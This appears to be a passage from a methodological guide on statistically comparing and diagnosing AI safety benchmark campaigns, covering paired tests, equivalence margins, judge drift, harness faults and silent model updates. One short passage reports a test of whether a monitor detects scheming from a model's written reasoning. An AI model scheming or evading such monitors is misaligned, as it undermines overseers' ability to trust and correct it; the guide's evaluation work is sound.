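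A team needs this correction only if it is making a claim about requests of this kind in general. For a claim about these particular prompts, it can use McNemar's test as it stands, because two runs of an unchanged test have independent random errors even on similar prompts.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", meaning performance on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of the 22 models tested on three capability benchmarks differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two people could therefore analyse the same pair of campaigns correctly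 and reach different verdicts because they were estimating different targets.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. A team comparing campaigns could fit such a model to the individual labels, with a term for the campaign and a random effect for each prompt. The campaign term would estimate the shift in the log-odds of an unsafe response between campaigns. These mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions, which a team should check against its data.

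Other official guidance is more general. NIST's January 2026 draft of a companion document, AI 800-2, covers the analysis and reporting of benchmark results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document of nine countries and the EU, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare outputs. But the document concentrates on capability tests and does not cover refusal testing or how to interpret results.

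### Many categories

Safety benchmarks usually report a score for each category of harm. If a team runs independent tests on 11 categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 43%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a difference in any one category needs a p-value below 0.0045 to count as significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, only the category with 0.004 counts as changed, because 0.012 is above 0.005.

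A team that only wants to know whether anything has changed can combine the categories into one test. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to do this:

- The pooled test adds up the changed labels from all categories and applies McNemar's test once. It works best when all categories shift in the same direction, as they might with a stricter judge. Opposite shifts cancel out.
- The "max drop" test takes the category with the largest shift relative to its noise and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one as large. It is best at finding a change in a single category.
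- Fisher's method (not to be confused with Fisher's exact test) combines the p-values of all the categories and is a compromise between the other two.

The choice of test can change the result. For one compressed version of Llama, the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the other two gave 0.01, because compression hurt scores on some benchmarks more than others. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. A team comparing campaigns should either choose one test before it sees the scores, or run all three and divide the 5% threshold by three.

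### Testing for agreement

To show that two campaigns agree, a team has to show that the difference between them is too small to matter. It first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) credits to Schuirmann in 1987. One test has to reject the possibility that the true rate has risen by the margin or more, and the other the possibility that it has fallen by the margin or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the rates agree to within the margin. An equivalent check is whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The figure is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.)

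Suppose the team chose a margin of three points before the second campaign. The results for 10% against 12% are:

| | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Evidence of a difference? | Agreement within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.6 | −3.0 to +7.0 | −2.2 to +6.2 | No | Not shown |
| Paired | 1.4 | −0.8 to +4.8 | −0.3 to +4.3 | No | Not shown |

Neither analysis shows that the campaigns differ significantly or that they agree, so the team needs more data. Even if both campaigns had found exactly 30 unsafe responses, the unpaired 90% interval would have run from −4.0 to +4.0 points, too wide to claim agreement within three points. With the same number of changed labels, the paired interval would have run from −2.3 to +2.3 points, narrow enough to claim agreement.

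Inconclusive results seem to be the norm in published evaluations. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of public benchmark results. In about 71% of the pairs, the data could show neither a difference nor agreement within two points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. AI developers make similar claims about safety. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes the model as "on par" with its predecessor on unsafe content, and adds that most of the regressions are not statistically significant. The lack of significance would support the claim only if the tests were large enough to rule out regressions that matter.

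With enough data, a difference can also be statistically significant yet fall within the margin the team set in advance. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of ten points between the languages. McNemar's test found significant differences for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models for which the comparison was meaningful passed the equivalence test. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for most safety scores, however, because scores of 2% and 10% would count as agreeing.

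#### Choosing a margin

Whether two campaigns are judged to agree depends on the margin as well as the data. If the team in the example had chosen a margin of five points, the paired comparison would have passed. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* shows that small changes in the margin can change many verdicts, so a team that picks the margin after seeing the results can often get the answer it wants.

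Researchers justify their margins in various ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and repeats the tests with margins of three and seven. The margin for a safety score is naturally based on the decision that depends on the score. If a model at 4% would pass a release limit of 5%, a margin of three points is too wide, because it would treat a failing score of 7% as the same result. The five-point margin in *The Deterministic Horizon* was too wide for its purpose because it equalled the smallest effect that would have counted as important, so passing the test did not rule out an effect of almost that size.

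Narrow margins require many prompts. The table shows how many prompts each campaign needs for an 80% chance of passing, if the true rate is 10% in both campaigns and each prompt runs once.

| Margin | Paired, 6% of labels change | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 620 |
| 3 points | 570 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 5,100 | 15,400 |

The paired figures come from *n* = 8.56 × *f*/*m*², where *f* is the share of labels that change and *m* is the margin. The unpaired figures use 2*p*(1 − *p*) in place of *f*. Singh publishes similar tables for capability benchmarks, but uses 6.18 instead of 8.56. That value accounts for the result missing the margin on only one side, so it gives a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%. Singh's figures should therefore be about 39% higher. For example, a two-point margin on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, requires about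 3,000 questions, not 2,164.

If the claim is only about the benchmark's own 300 prompts, running all of them twice in each campaign would also be enough for a three-point margin.

The standard formulas are especially misleading in equivalence tests when rates are near 0%. If both campaigns find no unsafe responses, the standard error is zero, so the campaigns appear to agree within any margin. In that case, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval for the difference of plus or minus 0.9 points with 300 prompts in each campaign, and 8.5 points with 29.

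To claim that every category agrees, a team must show that each one passes the equivalence test at the 5% level, but it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. It does need to correct for them if it wants to list which categories agree. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, 17% of the comparisons passed before correction and 8% after.

A Bayesian analysis is a more direct way to test whether the campaigns agree. With the uniform priors that Bowyer and colleagues use, and without pairing, there is about a 78% probability that the true rate rose between the campaigns and about a 63% probability that the two rates are within three points of each other. Many readers will find these figures easier to use than two p-values, and they show just as clearly that 300 prompts were too few.

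### GPT-5.1 Thinking in two system cards

OpenAI published unsafe-content scores for gpt-5.1-thinking when it released the model on 12 November 2025. It published scores for the model again on 11 December, in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as a comparison for GPT-5.2. Both documents also cover gpt-5.1-instant, the faster model in the same family. The table gives the scores, converted to unsafe rates, for the nine categories that have the same name in both documents.

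| Category | Thinking, November | Thinking, December | Instant, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Sexual content | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.9% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Hate | 16.1% | 17.6% | 10.3% |
| Harassment | 25.3% | 25.1% | 16.4% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Violence | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Mental health | 31.6% | 31.6% | 11.7% |
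| Emotional reliance | 21.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% |

The personal-data result looks the most worrying, with a rise from 0% to 6.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations in each category, but the scores suggest that this one has 29. For all the models in both documents, the original safe rates for personal data are always 1.000, 0.966 or 0.931, which match 29, 28 and 27 safe responses out of 29. A multiple of 29 would fit equally well, and so would some much larger sets.

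If there were 29 conversations, the rise is from zero to two unsafe responses. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.49, and Newcombe's 95% interval for the change runs from −6 to +22 percentage points. The result is therefore no evidence of a change, but the interval is too wide to show agreement within any useful margin. At the same rates, 58 conversations would give a rise from zero to four (p = 0.12), and 87 would give a rise from zero to six (p = 0.03), although the latter would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine categories.

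A paired test is possible here even without the individual labels. November had no unsafe responses, so if both campaigns used the same 29 conversations, each of December's two unsafe responses must be a change from safe to unsafe. McNemar's exact test on two changes in the same direction gives p = 0.50.

However, the conversations may not always have been the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card*, from September 2025, reports an unsafe rate of 12.3% for personal data for an earlier model, gpt-5-thinking. In November OpenAI reported 3.4% for a model of the same name. No whole number of responses out of 29 gives 12.3%, so OpenAI probably changed the set between the two reports, and it could have changed it again before December.

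There is no comparable clue to the set size for the other categories. If we treat the campaigns as independent, the fall in sexual content would be significant at the 5% level with about 600 conversations in each campaign, the fall in sexual content involving minors with about 500, and the rise in hate with about 4,800. With paired labels, considerably fewer conversations would probably be enough, but OpenAI hasn't released those labels.

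All nine of gpt-5.1-instant's scores in the table are identical to three decimal places in both documents, as are its six scores on tests with images. A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce all of them. In Singh's collection, only 8.5% of the pairs had exactly the same score. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI copied the November scores into the December table, though this too is an inference. If so, each score was measured only once, and the match is not evidence that the test is reproducible.

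OpenAI's note leaves it unclear whether it remeasured earlier models or copied their scores. OpenAI writes that the scores for these models come from their "latest versions" and may differ slightly from those published at launch, which suggests new measurements. But it cites the November document as the source of one older model's jailbreak score, so it carried over at least that figure. Some of gpt-5.1-thinking's scores may be copies too, because its rates for violence, mental health and emotional reliance are unchanged, as are all six of its image scores. The unchanged 31.6% for mental health is quite possibly a single measurement printed twice, so it may not show that the result was reproduced.

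Several other scores can't be compared. In November OpenAI reported separate scores for violent and non-violent illicit requests, and for two kinds of self-harm request. In December it reported one score for each pair. Merging two categories would normally give a rate between their separate rates, but gpt-5.1-thinking's self-harm rates were 4.2% and 5.0% in November, and its merged rate was 6.3% in December. Merging alone therefore can't explain the December rate, and without the set sizes readers can't calculate how much the underlying rates changed.

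The jailbreak test has a similar problem. The unsafe rate for gpt-5.1-thinking rose from 3.3% to 4.1%, but the December document describes a test set from which OpenAI had removed the examples that all its models handled safely. Removing safe examples raises the unsafe rate even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI doesn't say when it filtered the set, so the November score may or may not come from the same one.

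## Finding the cause when two campaigns disagree

A significance test can show that two campaigns differ by more than chance, but not which step between prompt and score caused the difference. To keep costs down, the team searches for the cause in a fixed order. It first checks that both campaigns tested the same version of the model. It then has each campaign's judge label the other campaign's stored responses, and reads transcripts for answers that a harness cut off or parsed incorrectly. It pays for new runs only after these checks, and changes one component at a time in those runs.

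### The 2024 pilot by three safety institutes

In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Even so, their scores differed by more than five points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*).

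The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their harnesses extracted the final answer from a response and how much text they allowed the model to produce. After joint debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
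| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so Singapore gained about 83 correct answers without any change to the model. The Network doesn't say how much of this gain came from fixing each of the two faults. Running the corrected software on the old transcripts would show this, because it would recover every answer already in the text. The rest of the gain would come from the longer limit.

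The debugging may not have removed every difference, because the UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points. The ± figures match one standard error for 1,319 questions, so the standard error of this gap is 0.8 points (p = 0.04 in an unpaired test). The UK apparently used different worked examples, which is one possible reason for the gap.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The scores, which measure how closely the model's answers match the reference answers, ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The US and UK prompts differed in both step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions, so these results can't show which mattered.

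Neither is a safety benchmark, and the Network said it was studying methods, not trying to produce safety results. The pilot is still the clearest published case of separate institutions finding out why their scores differed. They could do it because they had each other's code and transcripts, which outsiders comparing two published scores don't have.

### Whether both campaigns tested the same model

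If a model's weights are public, two teams can compare checksums of the files and the numerical precision they used. With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, they have only a name. The name may be an alias, which the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends, or a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the alias deepseek-chat had passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. If the logs show two different snapshots, the campaigns tested different models, and a gap between their results is not a failure to reproduce. Rerunning the older snapshot, if the provider still offers it, will show whether the version explains the gap.

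Two campaigns that list the same model name may still have tested different systems, because a user of a hosted model gets more than its weights. The provider can keep the name and change the system prompt, the classifiers that screen requests and responses, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" without naming the dated snapshot that was tested.

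Two campaigns can also disagree because they ran the same model on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Such a filter could lower a model's unsafe rate on a safety benchmark even though the weights are identical. Hosts can also change a model's responses by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks and affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

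#### Testing for a silent change

The most sensitive tests ignore the content of long responses and look at the probabilities behind a single word piece. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output together with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

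1. Send the prompt *N* times in each period (they used ten in their experiments) and average the log-probability of each token.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two periods' averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result *S*.
3. Shuffle the 2*N* requests between the periods many times and recalculate *S*. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the observed value.

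In experiments on small open models, this method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers also monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months, using a much stricter threshold, and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per model per year, which would give a model about a one-in-five chance of changing between campaigns three months apart. However, rates varied widely between providers, and the 19 OpenAI models showed no changes.

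Only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, their *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model usually makes it return the same one every time. The tester finds about five of these prompts, records the answers to 50 requests for each, and later compares them with the answers to three more requests for each. Over 23 days, this method flagged changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

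Both methods need measurements from the time of the first campaign. A team that made none can send the same prompts again with the same settings and compare the new responses with the stored ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two collections of whole responses could have come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of the text using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples share a distribution.

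When the weights are public, the team can also compare the hosted model with a copy it runs itself. Gao and colleagues did this for Llama models from nine commercial providers, and some hosted versions differed more from the original than an entirely different model would. *DiFR* (2025) describes a variant by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one hosted response per prompt. It ranks that response among about 100 from the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

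A positive result doesn't explain the gap in safety scores, because these tests can react to a new graphics processor and none of them can distinguish a change of infrastructure from a change of model. The tests can also come back negative when safety behaviour has changed, because a new filter that acts only on harmful requests would leave the answer to "x" unchanged. The team should also compare responses to the benchmark's own prompts and look for error codes or identical refusal messages that appear in only one campaign.

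### Exchanging the judges

If the team stored the model's responses, it can test the judge without running the model again. Suppose the rise in the March and June example, from 12 to 21 unsafe responses out of 300, is larger than chance would explain. The team has the June judge label the March responses and the March judge label the June responses. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| March responses, June judge | June responses, March judge | Explanation |
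|---|---|---|
| 21 unsafe | 12 unsafe | The judge accounts for the whole rise |
| 12 unsafe | 21 unsafe | The responses changed, so the cause is the model, the prompts or the harness |
| 16 unsafe | 17 unsafe | The judge and the responses each account for about half |
| 12 unsafe | 12 unsafe | The June judge is stricter, but only about something that is new in the June responses |

The last outcome could happen if the model began explaining its refusals at length and the June judge counted some of those explanations as harmful. Neither the new judge nor the new responses alone would have raised the unsafe rate.

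The March judge should also relabel the March responses. If it no longer finds about 12 unsafe, the judge has changed, which can easily happen with a hosted model. McNemar's test can compare the March and June judges because they label the same texts. For example, if the June judge changes ten of the March labels from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe, p = 0.01.

#### Five prompt sets and five scorers

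Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They crossed the prompt sets of five safety benchmarks with the five scorers, giving 25 combinations for each of 13 open models. To measure the effect of the scorer, they held the prompt set fixed and took the standard deviation of the unsafe rate across scorers. To measure the effect of the prompts, they held the scorer fixed and took the standard deviation across prompt sets. Changing the scorer made the larger difference (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call the gap only suggestive.

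That caution seems right, since even a one-sided test gave p = 0.05. Nine of the 13 models were fine-tuned or had their refusals deliberately removed, and the gap was smaller for the standard chat models. A team shouldn't assume that the judge caused a disagreement, but exchanging judges is easy enough to try early.

The breakdown by scorer and prompt set is more useful for diagnosis. Results from JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details before it labels a response unsafe, varied least across prompt sets (a standard deviation of 5.6 points). Results from StrongREJECT's scorer, which also rates how specific and convincing a response is, varied most (14.2 points). HarmEval's prompt set was the most sensitive to the choice of scorer, at 19.7 points. HarmEval selected prompts for toxic wording, which doesn't guarantee that the responses are clearly safe or unsafe.

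Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. Some were questions about how a harmful practice works, with no request for instructions. Others described a hypothetical situation, or led the model to refuse and then explain the topic anyway. If two campaigns disagree mainly on prompts like these, the judges probably use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

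Campaigns can also disagree about which of two models is safer. In this experiment, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations, but one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. Benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud (an average rank correlation of 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29).

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a scorer's judge model from that of its instructions. A team that traces a gap to the scorer can separate the two by giving the old instructions to the new judge model and the new instructions to the old one.

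#### Which judge is right

Exchanging judges shows that they differ, but not which one is correct. To find that out, people have to label at least the responses on which the judges disagree, without seeing either judge's label.

How often judges go wrong depends on the task. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), two models graded the same stored answers to cybersecurity questions and agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. These questions have reference answers, which makes grading easy. Even so, the main judge was right in only 113 of the 120 difficult cases the researchers selected.

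Judging what an AI agent has done is much harder. The institutes' third joint exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Its two judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts as they worked. If two agent campaigns use different judges, that difference alone could easily produce a gap of several points.

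### Cut-off, empty and misread responses

A harness can lose or change an answer before it reaches the judge, and transcripts are the best place to find this. The team should read the transcript for every prompt whose label changed, plus a random sample of the others. For each response, it should record the length, whether the model finished or hit the token limit, any error message, and the exact text the harness passed to the judge.

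Berriche and colleagues show how large these effects can be. They tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totalling 48,662 questions and found 15 kinds of fault. The benchmarks measure knowledge and analysis, not safety, so higher scores in the table are better.

| What differed | Benchmark and model | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule and token limit | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% |
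| Token limit | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% (5 tokens) | 81.4% (16 tokens) |
| Sampling | CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | 17.2% (greedy) | 57.2% (temperature 1.0) |
| Rule for matching answers | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% (exact match) | 80.0% (match at the start) |
| Unreadable answers | CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | 0.2% (counted as wrong) | 100.0% (left out) |
| How the model answers | RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | 45.7% (written answer) | 86.6% (likeliest option) |

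In the first row, the harness stopped generating at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while it was still reasoning, so every answer was empty. In the second, the host rejected every request because it required a token limit of at least 16, and the 0.3% score came from stray letters in the error messages. The 100% for Gemma-4 was calculated from two readable answers out of 1,000.

On a capability benchmark, a broken harness usually produces a suspiciously low score, and somebody investigates. On a safety benchmark, it could produce an unsafe rate near zero, because a judge would probably label an empty response or an error message as safe. A team hoping for that result might not investigate. A token limit can also cut off a response before it reaches the harmful part. If one campaign has a much lower unsafe rate than the other, the first thing to compare is the share of empty, cut-off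 and failed responses in each.

The team can test some of these explanations without generating new responses. If the campaigns used different token limits, it can cut the longer responses to the shorter limit and have the same judge label them again. If the gap closes, the difference in limits explains it. With a reasoning model, the team also has to know whether the limit covered the hidden reasoning, because the model can reach the limit before it writes any answer.

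An agent can often run out of tokens even when the token limit isn't what causes it to fail. In the third joint exercise, one agent ran out on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the logs to work out the results under smaller limits, counting only the successes that finished within each limit. It also tested the agent with the limit raised from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. This produced almost no extra successes, so the agent was failing for other reasons and using up its tokens in the process.

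Agent transcripts can also reveal faults in the test environment. According to UK AISI, the two agents in this part of the exercise ran into bugs in the virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but if only one of two campaigns had such bugs, their scores could differ for a reason unrelated to the model.

#### Four kinds of evidence

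Berriche and colleagues sort the evidence for each fault into four kinds, and the same division helps when a team compares campaigns.

- A dataset audit examines the questions and reference answers without using model responses. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer, and found that the reference was wrong in 238. For two campaigns, the equivalent is to confirm that the prompts and any reference answers are identical.
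- Rescoring applies a different extraction rule, judge or way of averaging to stored responses. The responses stay fixed, so the whole difference comes from the new rule.
- Regeneration produces new responses after a change to the prompt or settings. The difference then includes the ordinary variation between runs.
- Paired evaluation puts the same questions through two methods that can't share a response, as in the last row of the table above, where one method reads a written answer and the other ranks the options by probability.

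A small difference in scores is harder to interpret when the responses were regenerated than when they were only rescored. Berriche and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary over repeated runs, so a two-point difference after regeneration could be chance, though a 40-point difference is unlikely to be.

### Changing one component at a time

If stored responses don't explain the gap, the team needs new ones. The most informative run repeats the March campaign exactly, with the same harness, settings and judge. If the unsafe rate returns to 4%, the cause is one of the differences between the March and June set-ups. If it comes out near 7%, the most likely cause is a change in the hosted model or in something nobody recorded.

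To repeat a campaign, the team needs the configuration that actually ran, but published descriptions often omit or misstate parts of it. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks. The documentation left 36 of the 72 entries undefined and conflicted with the released code on 8 more. For example, CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its code never sets one.

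Once the team has reproduced the old result, it changes one component to its June value, runs the test, and changes it back before trying the next. With six components, this takes six new configurations, while testing every combination would take 64. If the list of differences is long and a single cause seems likely, it is faster to change half of them at once and keep halving the group that changes the score.

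Each arrangement needs enough runs to detect the gap. With the variances from the earlier pilot example, the difference between two single runs on the same 300 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points. That is too large for finding the cause of a three-point gap, but averaging four runs of each arrangement reduces it to 0.7 points.

Changing one component at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. One of the audited benchmarks, AthenaBench, has a task whose software reads only the last line of the response. A model prompted to reason step by step may give the right answer earlier and get no credit, so the prompt's effect on the score depends on the software. Scores on this task varied by up to 40 points with the style of prompt. To check for combined effects, the team can repeat the changes in the other direction, starting from the June set-up and restoring one March component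 at a time. If a component changes the score by a different amount in each direction, it interacts with another component.

#### What the institutes learned from testing agents

The third joint exercise followed this procedure for hacking tasks. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same two open models, labelled E and F, with identical settings to check that their set-ups were consistent. They used Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks, with a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task. Each institution then varied some settings, one at a time. They varied the prompts at a temperature of 1.0, so they also ran a separate comparison at that temperature.

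Most changes had little effect on the success rate. In the statistical model of all the results, neither rewording the prompt nor removing one tool made a significant difference. UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had limited statistical power, so these results don't rule out moderate effects. The agents did behave differently without the tool for running Python code. They found other ways to run it, and on Intercode one agent used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. Two campaigns can therefore report similar scores for agents that worked very differently.

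Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F was hardly affected. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the detailed results in the full report support the version given here.) Model F's other sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens at every step and Model E's did not, which Seah and colleagues suggest is why raising the temperature affected Model E more. Two campaigns that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore still be sampling differently.

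In the fraud and leakage tests, the highest pass rate for any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier joint exercise on conversations. The models, tasks and topics all differed between the two exercises, so UK AISI treats the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe. The agents' pass rates can't be converted into unsafe rates, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task.

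Sometimes the team can't isolate the cause because the old snapshot or judge is no longer available or the original harness won't run. Berriche and colleagues had this problem with some faults, so they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. They reported the result as an estimate rather than a controlled test, since the affected model might have scored differently from the others even without the fault.

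## Choosing and running a shared baseline

When the results of two campaigns disagree, the team often can't find the cause because the first campaign left nothing to measure again. A team that expects to test models repeatedly can avoid this by measuring some of the same material in every campaign. It needs three controls: a stored set of responses, a baseline model with fixed weights, and a sample of human-labelled responses.

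### What each control detects

The stored responses are the easiest control to run. The judge relabels them in every campaign, and because the texts never change, any shift larger than the judge's own randomness means the judge has drifted. Since the set is for detecting changes in the judge, it should include many unsafe and borderline responses from several models and needn't represent any one model. If the judge contributes 0.005 to the within-prompt variance, as in the earlier pilot example, a single rescoring of 300 responses has a standard error of only 0.4 points.

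The baseline model answers the prompts again in every campaign, so a change in its score can reveal drift anywhere in the pipeline, from the prompts and sampling settings to the judge. The score can't show which part changed, and new responses each time also make it noisier.

Both of these controls can stay steady while the judge is wrong in every campaign, so the team also needs human labels. Suppose people have labelled 100 stored responses unsafe and 200 safe. In March the judge flags 90 of the unsafe responses and 4 of the safe ones, and in June it flags 95 and 12. If the same error rates hold for a tested model whose true unsafe rate is 4%, its measured rate would be 5.5% in March and 9.6% in June. Nearly all of that rise comes from false alarms, which matter most for safe models because most of their responses are safe.

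Human labels need checking too. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people checked factual claims that an automated grader had already assessed, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

The human-labelled sample should include new responses from each tested model, because a judge can make mistakes on one model but not another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a probable case. One test measured whether a monitor could spot misconduct from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than the older GPT-5 Thinking on scenarios about scheming. After reading the misjudged samples, OpenAI concluded that much of the drop probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader that decided what counted as misconduct. Comparing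 the two models couldn't have exposed this fault, because the mismatch seems to have affected the newer model more.

| Stored responses | Baseline model | Judge against human labels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Good agreement | No drift large enough to detect |
| Shift | Shifts the same way | Agreement changes | The judge has changed |
| Steady | Shifts | Good agreement | Something before the judge has changed |
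| Steady | Steady | Poor agreement | The judge is wrong in both campaigns |

### What rescoring did to toxicity benchmarks

The best-documented case of judge drift involves Google's Perspective API, a free tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Researchers have used it for years to judge the output of language models. Google retrains it often, doesn't announce every update and doesn't let users call older versions.

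*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured how changes to the Perspective API affect toxicity scores by rescoring old text. The text came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored with the API by 2020. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number counted as toxic, with a score above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

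They then rescored the stored output of 37 models on HELM, a general benchmark that had scored each model once, when it was added, and kept the result. The benchmark was only about six months old, but the toxic fraction (the unsafe rate as scored by the API) changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. A Microsoft model fell two places although its score stayed at 9.6%.

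Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The 2022 paper on a method called UDDIA compared it with older methods by reusing scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs with one version of the API, UDDIA's main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' scores fell by different amounts, so compared with the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than in its published results, and an older method called DAPT looked less toxic. Subtracting one method's shift from all the scores would not have corrected this. Rescoring corrected it, and was possible because researchers had kept the output text and either published it or agreed to share it.

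Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the organisers of a benchmark like HELM keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the organisers should rescore every earlier model, and either remove any result they can't rescore or mark it as outdated.

### Concurrent and carried-over baselines

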